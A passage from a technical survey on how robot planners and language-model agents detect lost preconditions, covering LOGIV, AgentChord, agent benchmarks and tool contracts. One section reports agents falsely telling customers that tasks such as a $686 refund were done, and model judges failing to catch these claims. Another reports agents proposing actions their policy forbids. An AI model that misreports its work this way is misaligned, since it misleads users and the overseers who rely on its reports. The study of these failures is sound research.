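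VAL checks the new actions together with the retained ones. If a new action fails this check, the planner tries again with the same retained actions. If a retained action fails, LOGIV also replaces that action and the unfinished actions that depend on it. LOGIV attempts at most three rounds of repair for each failure and is not guaranteed to find a repair even if one exists.

The new actions always come before the retained ones. In the software release, the new test run would therefore come before the migration, an order that IPEM's repair does not guarantee.

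### What the experiments show

The main experiments tested three policies on ten simulated two-arm tasks from each of two benchmarks, RoboTwin V2 and BiCoord. One policy, π0.5, is a VLA, and the other two, AHA-WAM and Light-WAM, are world action models. Each was trained on the selected tasks. In runs without deliberate disturbances, the policies alone had an average success rate of 71.67% on RoboTwin V2 and 42.33% on BiCoord. With LOGIV, the averages rose to 82.33% and 57.67%.

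The researchers then introduced one disturbance per run, such as moving a pot 10 to 15 centimetres after the robot had lifted a can. They compared LOGIV with three recovery methods adapted from earlier systems. VeriGraph-PDDL replans the remaining task when a constraint fails. LERa-PDDL first uses images to analyse the failure, then replans. VLM-RP-BT inserts recovery actions into a behaviour tree, a structure that selects which action the robot tries next as conditions change. Each percentage below comes from 100 runs.

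| Policy and benchmark | Policy alone | Best of the three other methods | LOGIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RoboTwin V2 | 32% | 58% | 60% |
| AHA-WAM, RoboTwin V2 | 60% | 80% | 83% |
| Light-WAM, RoboTwin V2 | 58% | 70% | 72% |
| π0.5, BiCoord | 31% | 45% | 48% |
| AHA-WAM, BiCoord | 43% | 48% | 53% |
| Light-WAM, BiCoord | 39% | 46% | 49% |

Across the six rows, the policies alone completed 263 of 600 runs, the best other method in each row completed a total of 347, and LOGIV completed 365. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having any system that checks conditions and recovers from failures. LOGIV came first in every row, but its lead of 2 to 5 points is small for samples of 100.

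Restoring a lost condition was often not enough to finish the task, since the policy still had to carry out the remaining movements. With AHA-WAM on BiCoord, LOGIV restored the condition in 84% of the cases counted as recoverable, but only 53% of all disturbed runs succeeded.

To find out which parts of LOGIV mattered, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time. These tests used π0.5 on RoboTwin V2 with the same disturbances.

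| Version | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full LOGIV | 60% |
| No Graph Gate | 48% |
| Repair chosen by position in the plan instead of causal links | 52% |
| All remaining actions replanned | 54% |
| Repaired plan not validated | 57% |

The Graph Gate result is the most direct evidence for checking causal links on a robot. Without the Graph Gate, LOGIV did worse than all three other recovery methods, which scored between 56% and 58% with the same policy and tasks. A difference of 12 runs in 100 is uncertain, but its direction is what one would expect if the results of earlier actions are sometimes undone before a later action needs them.

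When it replanned everything, the robot also repeated an average of 1.6 valid completed actions, up from 0.2. A planner that starts from the correct state should not need to repeat them, so the repeats may come from errors in the estimated state or from a planner that accepts the first solution it finds. Removing the special treatment of unclear facts reduced the share of conditions restored from 72% to 59%, which supports taking another look before deciding.

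The real-robot trials had no deliberate disturbances. Over ten trials per task, LOGIV raised successes from 7 to 9 for putting a tomato in a bowl, from 3 to 5 for building with blocks, and from 2 to 3 for plugging in a network cable. In the block task, the robot sometimes displaced an earlier block while reaching for another, and the Graph Gate detected this. The cable task improved little because in most of the remaining failures the plug was aligned but did not go in, which a better plan cannot fix.

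Overall, the robot succeeded in 17 of 30 trials with LOGIV and 12 of 30 without it. If LOGIV made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The researchers describe the result as a trend.

The experiments also tested LOGIV under favourable conditions. The PDDL descriptions were written in advance and stayed fixed, so the tests don't show what happens when the model leaves out an important condition. In the simulations, the robot could recover from every disturbance with the available actions, and each task always had the same kind of disturbance. The paper leaves running time and computing requirements to future work. These could be considerable, since every action needs a check before and after it, and an unclear image can lead to several more checks.

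### Preparing recoveries before the robot starts

AgentChord, Xu and colleagues' system, prepares its responses to failures before the task begins. A multimodal model divides the task into subgoals and predicts failures that might occur during each movement, such as a cup tipping over. For each one, the system creates a check and a recovery path that rejoins the main plan. When a check detects a failure, the robot can switch to that path without waiting for a model to write a new plan.

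A check must report a failure several times in a row before it triggers a recovery. In the earlier example, with a 1% chance of error per check, requiring three consecutive failure reports would cut the chance of a false alarm over 50 checks to less than 1 in 20,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so it doesn't apply if the robot's hand blocks the camera's view for several seconds.

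Xu and colleagues compared AgentChord with the three earlier systems and with ReKep, which returns to a previous step when a condition fails. All five used GPT-5. The table gives averages over three simulated and six real tasks, with disturbances in both settings. Xu and colleagues did not report times for Inner Monologue.

| System | Success in simulation | Success on real robots | Time on real robots |
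|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Monologue | 79.2% | 59.2% | – |
| DoReMi | 92.5% | 66.7% | 143.5 s |
| ReKep | 92.5% | 65.0% | 107.1 s |
| Code-as-Monitor | 97.5% | 72.5% | 130.9 s |
| AgentChord | 99.2% | 77.5% | 92.2 s |

AgentChord succeeded 6 more times than Code-as-Monitor in 120 real-world trials, 20 for each task. Its speed advantage is clearer, as it took about 30% less time. Results were higher in simulation partly because the systems received the objects' exact positions. No experiment has compared AgentChord directly with LOGIV, and their success rates from separate tests are not comparable because the tasks and disturbances differ.

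AgentChord's checks are tied to the current movement. They can detect the loss of an earlier result if the model predicted that failure, but the graph has no general record of which conditions later actions need. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the model can miss rare or combined failures. In one handover task, someone moved the block unexpectedly, and the system did not work out that the receiving arm should back away, open its gripper and start again.

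Its rule for choosing recoveries may also be too strict. A recovery point must be no further from the goal than the last completed subgoal. If the bridge-building robot must put down the beam to restore a support, it ends up further from the goal than when it held the beam, so the rule could exclude the only recovery that works.

### Other ways to find and use the conditions

Some recent systems learn what a suitable starting scene looks like, so preconditions don't have to be written by hand. The system in *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2026) compares the current scene with stored scenes from successful runs. If the similarity falls below a threshold, a reasoning model looks for the problem and writes a corrective plan. An earlier version of the paper, *Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning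 for Failure-Resilient Embodied Agent* (2025), used four successful demonstrations per task and tested thresholds from 80% to 90%.

This approach can detect a problem before an action starts, but an overall similarity score may hide a decisive difference. If the score were the share of matching facts, a scene that matched on 19 of 20 would pass a 90% threshold even if the one mismatch was a missing support. Causal links avoid this problem because they identify the facts the plan depends on.

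*Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that separately tracks whether the robot has grasped an object, whether it holds on during transport, and whether the object rests stably after release. A slip during transport therefore doesn't erase the record of other subgoals the robot has already verified. In one test, the robot repeatedly failed to lift a lettuce by its upper leaves. It then gripped a narrower part and slid the lettuce along the counter into the sink.

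*ReSkill* (2026) also gives each step conditions for starting and finishing, and a check can return "unknown". During development, nearly all its plans changed from many small steps to a few large ones, with repeated attempts inside each step. This leaves fewer conditions to track between steps, but a monitor that checks only at step boundaries would detect a lost condition later, unless the step has its own checks.

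*Recova* (2026) uses one policy for the task and another for recovery. A monitor decides when to switch between them and verifies the result. If neither policy can make progress, a human operator demonstrates what to do. This could reduce the need to predict every failure, although the monitor still has to detect that the robot is stuck.

Demonstrations can also reveal which steps depend on others. *TaPeR* (Röfer, Stepanova and Valada, 2026) estimates these dependencies from a handful of demonstrations. When assembling an electronic device, for instance, the robot can insert the battery and circuit board in either order, but both must be in place before it closes the case. These dependencies could supply some of the structure that LOGIV gets from its hand-written model. To monitor the plan, a program would also need a physical definition of each dependency, so that it could check that the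 battery is still in place just before the case closes.

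## How often do language-model agents notice that their assumptions no longer hold?

A language-model agent often runs without a separate monitor, so it has to notice a lost condition from the results of its own tool calls. In the release plan, the agent has to see that the code has changed, perhaps by looking at the files again before the migration. It then has to recognize that the change undoes "tested", a condition the deployment needs. Finally, it has to hold back the migration and rerun the tests.

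An agent can fail at any of these points. It may never look at the files, it may read the new code without realizing that the old test result no longer applies, or it may remark that the tests are out of date and migrate anyway. Most benchmarks score only the outcome, which depends on all three steps. If an agent got each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would handle 51% of changes correctly, and the score would not show which step failed in the other 49%.

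### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) comes closest to measuring the first ability separately. The experiment used 24 multi-step tasks from a public benchmark of tool use, in which agents work with simulated file systems, travel bookings, share trading and other services. It tested six models, two each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Only one model in each pair reasons at length before it answers.

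A program introduced one fault into each run, except the comparison runs. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced explicit errors. With the fourth kind of fault, the call succeeded but the agent received a wrong value, because the program had changed a number by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

A language model then read the tool call, its result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told which runs contained a fault. It agreed with a human coder in 86% of the 92 cases both had coded.

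| What the tool returned | Runs | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3–94.1% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% |
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% |

The last row matters because an agent that complained about every result would appear to detect every fault without noticing any. Agents complained about 26.8% of correct results, so some of their complaints about wrong values probably had nothing to do with the fault. If 26.8% of runs would have produced a complaint whatever the tool returned, then agents noticed the wrong value in about 44% of the remaining runs (32.0 of 73.2 percentage points). The same correction lowers the rate for explicit errors only from 91% to 88%.

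This correction is rough, partly because Kraishan measured the baseline at the midpoint of each run, and the wrong values usually came earlier. But with the correction, agents appear to miss more than half of the wrong values, whereas the raw figure suggests that they notice most of them.

The three kinds of explicit error had almost the same detection rate, although each calls for a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message and pay less attention to the content of a result. To notice a wrong value, the agent has to compare it with something, such as the size of a fuel tank or an earlier version of a list. Some wrong values may have been impossible to notice because the agent had nothing to compare them with. The measure also counts a problem as missed if the agent noticed it but didn't mention it.

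Kraishan told the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, but this did not improve their detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. A short warning did improve detection in an earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues, but there the model only had to judge a single output. Checking may be harder for an agent that is also carrying out a plan.

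In the same experiment, the reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often. These results show that an agent can change its next action without recognizing what went wrong. They are weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because the experiment compared only three pairs of models and the difference in detection was clear mainly for Qwen.

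For the same kind of fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often, though part of this gap was due to differences between the models. Across all faults combined, the recovery rates were nearly equal, at 55.6% of runs when the agent noticed and 55.7% when it did not, because wrong values were the hardest faults to notice and among the easiest to recover from.

Even without a fault, two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a wrong value, the match rate was only slightly lower, at 60.4%. Wrong values can still do harm that doesn't appear in the end state, because the fault changed only what the agent read. If the agent told the user a wrong balance, the account itself would stay correct and the run could count as recovered.

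The release is harder than this test in one respect. Kraishan's agents had just received a result that contained the evidence. After the colleague's edit, the next result the agent sees is the migration's, which contains nothing about the code, so the agent has to decide to check the code itself.

### Changes that happen while the agent is working

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulated environments that change during the task. Each of the 227 tasks has one or more triggers. When the time, the location or the state of the environment meets a trigger's condition, the simulation changes a fact or makes a tool unavailable.

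In one task, an agent arranges a delivery of insulin to a clinic that is open until 17:00. After the vehicle has left, an emergency order shortens the clinic's opening hours, so the delivery must now arrive by 10:00. The agent can find the new hours by looking them up again. It then has to cancel the first delivery and send the insulin by a direct route in a different vehicle. No action in the plan produced the original opening hours, so in a causal-link diagram the link would run from START to the delivery.

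Hui and colleagues accepted a task only after running the original plan and confirming that the change made it fail. In 197 tasks the agent can still reach the goal another way, and a program checks the final state. In the other 30 the goal has become impossible, and the agent has to recognize this and tell the user. The table gives the average success rate over three runs for five of the models.

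| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8% | 31.3% | 23.7% | 52.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 52.2% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6% | 30.4% | 21.5% | 52.2% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36.6% | 27.9% | 15.8% | 63.3% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 5.1% |

The best model failed most of the easy tasks, which have a single, immediately visible conflict and need at most one corrective action. The best result was below 50% even when a model had eight attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once.

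Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs. They describe continuing to act on outdated information about the state as a dominant cause of failure. The agent keeps to its original plan and repeats the same calls with similar arguments instead of first checking the current state. In their example, it keeps trying a route after it becomes blocked.

They also describe two later problems. Some agents observe a failure but don't connect it to the change that caused it, for instance by treating a policy that forbids the action as a mistake in the arguments. Others adapt the plan but stop as soon as the new action succeeds. One agent moved resources to a new place without checking whether they covered the whole demand.

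Hui and colleagues do not report how many failures had each cause, so the 35.4% doesn't measure how often agents noticed the changes. An agent might notice a change and still fail to find a new plan. The four models they also tested without the triggers all did better without them, so the changes make the tasks harder, but this comparison doesn't separate failures to notice a change from failures to replan.

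In one experiment, researchers trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on successful runs from which another language model had removed blind retries and similar mistakes. The trained model made an average of 15.3 tool calls per task, compared with 32.7 for a version trained on the original runs. Success rose only from 23.1% to 25.1%. This suggests that learning not to repeat stale actions saved many tool calls but solved few additional tasks.

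### Withdrawing the actions that have lost their support

In the benchmark *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026), the agent does not have to look for changes or work out dependencies. It receives a list of prepared actions with the premises that each one needs, and then events such as the correction of a fact or the loss of a permission. At each step, the agent chooses one of eight options for every action, including proceeding, verifying, declining and withdrawing. No action is carried out, and a program compares the agent's choices with a fixed policy.

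If the release were one of these scenarios, the list would already show that the deployment needs "tested", and the loss of "tested" would appear as an event. The correct answer would be to withdraw the deployment and leave the other actions alone, so the migration would go ahead, as it does when an executor checks only the next action's preconditions.

Three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, were tested on 350 scenarios. The table combines the three test sets and shows results for the prompt used in Abouzahra's main results. Events in the scenarios made it necessary to withdraw 754 actions.

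| Model | Correctly withdrawn, of 754 | Wrongly withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 |

No model withdrew more than 6% of the actions it should have withdrawn on any test set, with any of the three prompts. Only one of 3,150 runs matched the policy from start to finish.

A missed withdrawal doesn't always mean that the model would have taken the action. Qwen2.5 7B often chose to verify or decline an action, which stops it for the moment but counts as a miss. This model proposed something the policy forbids in 31% to 50% of scenarios, compared with 78% to 95% for the other two models. But it also completed less useful work and was worse at leaving unaffected actions alone.

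The scenarios are highly artificial. They come from templates, and every premise is labeled with its initial status. The model has to update that status as events arrive, but it receives a list of the events and of each action's premises. In practice, an agent would have to discover the change and infer which actions depend on it. Low scores despite this help suggest that these models struggle to infer the consequences of a change. The long instructions, the eight options or the 384-token answer limit may also lower the scores, and Abouzahra acknowledges that the test does not isolate these causes.

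Training made a large difference in *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), in which Abouzahra compared four fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B. They correctly withdrew between 46% and 86% of the affected actions, but one version also withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had another source of support. The same false alarm arises when a causal link breaks but another action can supply the condition. The three versions whose training included examples with a surviving alternative withdrew at most one of the 34. All four failed to report illegitimate events, such as a forged permission, although the policy required it.

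A related benchmark, STALE (Chao and colleagues, 2026), describes changes in ordinary language instead of supplying labels. This is closer to what agents face in practice, because they have to work out for themselves what new information has made obsolete. According to Abouzahra, STALE tests whether agents update their picture of the world, resist outdated premises and adapt their later behaviour.

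### Claiming success after a failure

An agent that misses a problem may also report that it has finished the task. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 published runs by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In 1,730 of the runs, the final database did not match what the task required.

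In 616 of these failures, or 36%, the agent claimed in its last message to have done something it had not done. One agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contained neither change. In another 753 failures, the agent admitted that it could not finish or handed the customer to a person, and the remaining 361 were unclear. Advani sorted the messages by searching for typical phrases. Human labels matched the results for 91.5% of a sample of 200 messages.

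The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In the Qwen runs, the model's reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked without checking whether it had. The share also varied widely by type of task.

| Tasks | Runs | Failures | Failures reported as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and retail | 5,826 | 1,288 | 601 (47%) |
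| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 15 (3%) |

In the airline and retail tasks, the agent falsely told the customer that it had succeeded in about 10% of all runs, compared with 0.4% in the telecom tasks. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks can check the system independently. If the agent says the phone is working and the customer can see that it isn't, the agent may learn of the problem before the conversation ends.

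This explanation is plausible, but Advani presents it only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain of this kind and differs from the rest in other ways too. For example, repairing a phone connection may produce a more obvious result than changing a booking.

In a second benchmark, AppWorld, coding agents worked with apps for shopping, payments and music. They recorded a verdict on their own work in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of these (76%) the verdict was success. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani left out 3,120 runs that had stopped without a verdict, so 76% is not the rate for all failures.

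These figures mostly concern an agent's assumptions about its own actions, not assumptions like the one in the colleague's edit. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the database, and it usually goes wrong by assuming that it took the right action or that the action worked. Checking the final state against the goal would detect both mistakes, provided that the checking program has an exact specification of the goal.

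#### Can another model detect the false claims?

Advani asked five language models to read τ²-bench runs and judge whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The highest score for any judge and prompt was 0.64, and giving a judge the full task requirements did not raise it.

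A much simpler program did better than the judges, scoring about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It counted words and word pairs in the agent's messages and learned from labelled examples which ones went with false success. The judges seem to have taken confident language as evidence of success, while the program learned that certain confident phrases were a sign of false success.

The detector depends heavily on the wording of its training examples. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.7. It also doesn't check the database, so its output is only a guess based on how the agent writes.

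Two of Advani's comparisons may make the judges look worse than they are. In one, Advani reports that reviewing the most suspicious 10% of runs would find 72% of the false successes with the detector but only 13% with the best judge. The published recall and precision imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's sample but nearly half of the judge's. In the judge's sample, even a perfect method could find only about 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of the runs.

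The other comparison comes from AppWorld, where the best judge scored 0.54 and the detector 0.95. Every run in that test had failed, and the score measured how well each method separated false claims from honest ones. Since the judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task, a judge that correctly rejected every run would still score about 0.5. The τ²-bench scores of 0.64 and 0.83 are better evidence because that test included runs that had succeeded.

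### Failed preconditions in business and computer tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance, banking and consulting. In one type of task, a bank employee asks for access to an internal application, and the agent has to check the employee's role, existing access and required approvals before granting it. The benchmark, Thinkingbox, checks the final records and looks for changes the agent should not have made.

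Each model attempted every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, at 66.5% of attempts, but it succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of tasks. Kimi K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts, and all 20 times on 17.6% of tasks. A single correct run is therefore poor evidence that an agent will make the same checks next time.

Li and colleagues assigned each failed attempt to one main category, and on average 79.9% fell into the one they call tool usage. In these runs, the agent did not recover from a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes continued as if the action had worked. The category doesn't show how many failures began with a failed precondition.

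The percentages are also misleading about which models have this problem most often. Tool usage accounted for 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's failures and 65.8% of Mistral Large 3's. But Opus 5 failed much less often, so it had tool-usage failures in about 32% of its attempts, compared with 63% for Mistral. Stronger models have a higher share of these failures because they make few mistakes of other kinds.

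In Thinkingbox, only the agent changes the records, so any precondition that fails was either false from the start or made false by the agent. The benchmark tests how an agent responds to an unmet condition, but not whether it would notice if someone else withdrew an approval halfway through the task.

Such changes appear in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 3,100 runs on websites, computers, databases and simulated robots. As tasks gained more parts, the success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 fell sharply after a certain length, which was shorter for web and robot tasks than for computer and database tasks.

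Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories, one of which includes changes in the environment that the agent does not detect. For example, someone renames the columns of a database, and the agent keeps using the old names in its queries. Some of these queries return an error, while others run and give a wrong answer. In another example, a command fails for lack of permission, but the agent continues with commands that depend on it.

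In another kind of failure, the agent still has the relevant information but no longer uses it. A user tells an agent never to touch the payments tables, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index on one of them. The instruction is still in the text that the model reads at every step. There is no change for the agent to notice, but it fails to connect an old fact to a new action. It would have to make the same kind of connection with the test result in the release.

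Wang and colleagues used a language model to assign the categories, after comparing it with a human on 40 runs. The model and the human agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Two human experts agreed less with each other, at 0.61, so the categories leave room for interpretation. A run can also belong to several categories. For example, an agent that works from an outdated list of columns has missed a change, made a false assumption and perhaps written a bad plan.

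Problems with planning and memory accounted for a large part of the failures. Undetected changes may still matter in practice, because how often changes occur in a benchmark depends on its design. An agent that shares a busy database with other people may encounter many more changes.

### Which results may already be out of date?

Several of the lowest scores come from small or older models, most clearly in NAQD-Env and AppWorld, and to some extent in the tests by Kraishan and by Wang and colleagues. The strongest current agents may do better on these tests, although many companies use smaller models because they are cheaper.

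The best score on STT-Arena, set by Claude Opus 4.6, may be considerably higher by now. On Thinkingbox, that model succeeded in only 32.1% of attempts, less than half the rate of the later Claude Opus 5. But newer models don't always score higher. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts on Thinkingbox, while the older GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4%. Neither Kraishan nor Hui and colleagues tested Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the Thinkingbox scores can't show whether these models notice more wrong values or outside changes.

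A stronger model would probably find more of Kraishan's wrong values, because it could compare each result more carefully with what it already knows. But no model, however capable, can notice the colleague's edit from tool results that don't show it. To find the edit, the model has to reread the code before the migration, even though every earlier call has reported success and nothing suggests that it needs to.

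## Where do preconditions come from when the agent has only tools and instructions?

People usually write the preconditions and effects that a robot planner uses. A language-model agent starts with only an instruction from a user and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a short description and an input schema, which lists the arguments a call must contain and their types. None of these has to state what must be true before the call. Developers can write the missing preconditions, a program can learn them from documentation and records of past runs, or a language model can derive them from the user's request.

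### Why a well-formed call can still be wrong

Suppose a shop's agent has a refund tool whose schema requires an order number and a positive amount. A call to refund $80 for order 4417 fits the schema, but the shop gives refunds only after customers return the goods, and this customer still has them. Validating the call against the schema misses the problem because the schema describes only the call, not whether the goods have been returned.

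To test whether the goods were returned, a program has to look up the return in the shop's records. Adding a "goods returned" field to the schema would not help, because the model would fill in the field itself, and validating the field would only check that the model had written "true" or "false".

A tool contract states, in a form that a program can check, what must hold before and after a call. *Contract2Tool* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) distinguishes a contract, which describes when a call is appropriate and what it changes, from a schema, which describes how to call the tool.

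### A contract for the deployment

A contract for the deploy step (a4) of the release plan could look like this.

| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Arguments | version, and destination (test server or public service) |
| Before the call: "tested" | this version has the same fingerprint as the code that last passed the tests |
| Before the call: "migrated" | the database has the format this version expects |
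| After the call | the destination reports that it is running this version |
| Update | "live" becomes true if the destination is the public service |

Suppose the developer leaves "tested" out of the deploy call's preconditions. After the colleague's edit and the migration, the state is {backup, migrated}, so the call passes the precondition test. It also passes the result test, because the service is running the version the agent requested. Users get untested code, just as they would without any checks, but the log shows two passed tests. This false assurance can cause further harm if people stop checking by hand.

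The omission also removes the causal link (a1, tested, a4), and regression gives {backup} instead of {backup, tested} as the condition before the migration. Neither the goal nor any other action requires "tested", so a planner no longer needs to include the tests. The shortest plan becomes a2, a3, a4, and every step satisfies its contract.

The contract as written is too strict in other situations. If the team wants to run its tests on a test server, it has to deploy the code there first, but the contract requires "tested" before any deployment, so neither step can come first. The contract can also block a repair. If the new version fails at night, the agent may try to restore the previous one, which ran well for months but no longer has a test record. The contract would then prevent the restore while customers wait. The developer could fix both problems by requiring "tested" only when a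 version goes to the public service for the first time.

### How ToolGate applies a contract

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, build a loop around a language model that tests contracts before and after each call. They write a contract for a tool t as

$$\{P_t\}\; t\; \{Q_t\},$$

in the style of the logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969 for reasoning about programs. $P_t$ is the precondition and $Q_t$ is the test that the result must pass. Developers could write such contracts by hand, although Liu and colleagues drew on the tools' official documentation for their structured descriptions.

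ToolGate keeps a trusted state, in which every entry has a name, a value and a type. For a question about the weather, the state might contain the text "New York" under the name "location". When the model asks for a tool, the program goes through these steps:

1. It searches the tool descriptions and ranks up to ten candidates.
2. It skips any candidate whose precondition does not hold in the trusted state.
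3. It has the arguments generated for the next remaining candidate and calls the tool.
4. It tests the result, then either updates the trusted state or discards the result and tries another candidate.

If S is the trusted state and r is the result, the new state is

$$S' = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Update}_t(S, r) & \text{if } r \text{ is well formed and } Q_t(S, r) \text{ holds,} \\ S & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

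Discarding a result is safe when the tool only looks something up, but risky when the tool changes something. Suppose the refund tool pays the customer but returns an incomplete receipt. The result test fails, the trusted state still shows no refund, and the program moves on to the next candidate, which may pay the customer again. After a failed result test from such a tool, the program should check the account before trying anything else.

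The trusted state changes only when a tool result passes its test. This keeps out invented values, but it also means the state doesn't reflect events that no tool has reported. After the colleague's edit, "tested" would remain in the trusted state until a tool call read the code again. The deploy contract above needs the current fingerprint, so a program that checks the contract has to read the code as well as the stored entry.

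Liu and colleagues removed the tests one at a time to measure how much each one contributed. The table shows the average success rate for three groups of tasks, 118 in total, involving navigation, code repositories and finance.

| Version | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ToolGate | 57.0% | 38.0% |
| No precondition test | 52.5% | 34.5% |
| No result test | 46.2% | 30.9% |
| Neither test | 37.6% | 27.2% |

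Removing the precondition test lowered GPT-5.2's success rate by 4.5 percentage points, or about five tasks, and removing the result test lowered it by more than twice as much. This doesn't mean that preconditions matter less in general, because the success rate doesn't give extra weight to stopping a harmful call, and many calls with a false precondition would just have returned an error.

On the same benchmark, ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all tool calls, 17.6% at the precondition test and 11.8% at the result test. The precondition rejections break down as follows:

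- 8.4% of calls contained invented values, such as the identifier of a file that didn't exist.
- 5.1% broke the schema or had the wrong format.
- 4.1% lacked something that an earlier step should have supplied.

A schema check alone would have stopped only the calls in the wrong format. The breakdown does not quite match the published algorithm, which tests the precondition before generating the arguments. The checks for invented values and wrong formats must therefore run later, at a point the algorithm does not show.

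### Learning contracts from documentation and past runs

Writing contracts by hand is a lot of work when an agent has hundreds of tools, and a contract can become outdated whenever its tool changes. Suresh Babu and Iyer had language models write the contracts. Each contract lists the facts a tool requires and produces, a risk level and sometimes a cost. A separate program then translates different names for the same fact into a fixed vocabulary and removes any facts not in it.

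This method was tested on 100 artificial tools, mainly for calendars, email and files, and the results were compared with reference contracts. The scores for preconditions and effects are F1 scores, which combine the share of listed facts that are correct with the share of correct facts that the model listed. A perfect score is 1.

| Evidence given to the model | Preconditions | Effects | Whole contract matches |
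|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| The above and schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| The above and documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |
| The above and records of runs (Claude Opus 4.8 only) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 77% |

The table overstates the benefit of the records because the first four rows are averages over several models, while the last row is for one of the strongest.

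The models found almost every precondition once they had the schema. This suggests that most of the preconditions in the benchmark correspond to tool arguments, such as the identifier of the calendar event to change. A condition like "the goods have come back" has no matching argument, so the high scores aren't evidence that a model would find it.

The errors that mattered most were in the effects. The documentation describes a calendar search as returning a list of events, so several models recorded that as its effect. But the tool for changing an event requires an event identifier, and no contract listed one as an effect, so the link between the two tools was lost. This is serious here because a filter uses the contracts to show the agent only the tools it needs next.

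Suresh Babu and Iyer tested the filter at 283 points in correctly solved tasks. With contracts that Opus 4.8 had written from documentation, the filter showed the right tool at 84.1% of these points, no tool at 7.8% and a wrong tool at 8.1%. With records of runs, it showed the right tool at all 283. The records contain the state before and after each call, so the model can detect that a search makes an event identifier available.

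Agents completed 98.0% of their tasks with the learned contracts, 99.0% with the reference contracts, and 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools. However, the records came mainly from successful runs in the same benchmark, so they probably contained the connections needed for the test. Real logs are likely to leave out rarely used tools and unusual outcomes.

Records of successful runs also provide more information about effects than about preconditions. Thousands of facts hold before a successful deployment, and the log doesn't show which ones were necessary. A failed run can help identify a precondition, for example if the deployment crashes because the database still has the old format. But no crash would reveal the precondition "tested", because the deploy tool accepts untested code, and the tool's documentation is unlikely to include a team's own rule. If the team has always tested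 first, a model might infer the rule from that habit, but it could just as easily mistake a coincidence for a rule, for example if every past deployment happened on a Tuesday.

Another gap in the contract format is that it lists the facts a tool produces but not the facts it makes false. A contract for a code editor could therefore record that the file has changed, but not that "tested" no longer holds. A program that relied on these contracts could not detect that an edit is a threat.

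### Deriving conditions from the user's request

Some conditions apply to only one task. If a user asks an agent to update a database but not to delete anything without permission, no general contract for the database tool will contain that rule. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) derives such conditions from the request.

A language model first translates the request into a goal in Prolog, a logic programming language, with parameters and labels for any restrictions. Next, a model divides the goal into ordered steps and gives each one a tool, a precondition and a postcondition, which is a fact that should hold after the step. It can also mark a step as needing the user's confirmation, and it lists dangerous text, such as a command that deletes every file. During the run, a program checks each action the agent proposes.

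The program keeps a set of established postconditions. It allows a step if the step has no precondition or its precondition is in the set. When it approves a step, it adds the step's postcondition to the set. If a precondition is missing, the program blocks the action and suggests a step that would supply it. It also prevents the agent from declaring the task finished until the last step's postcondition is in the set.

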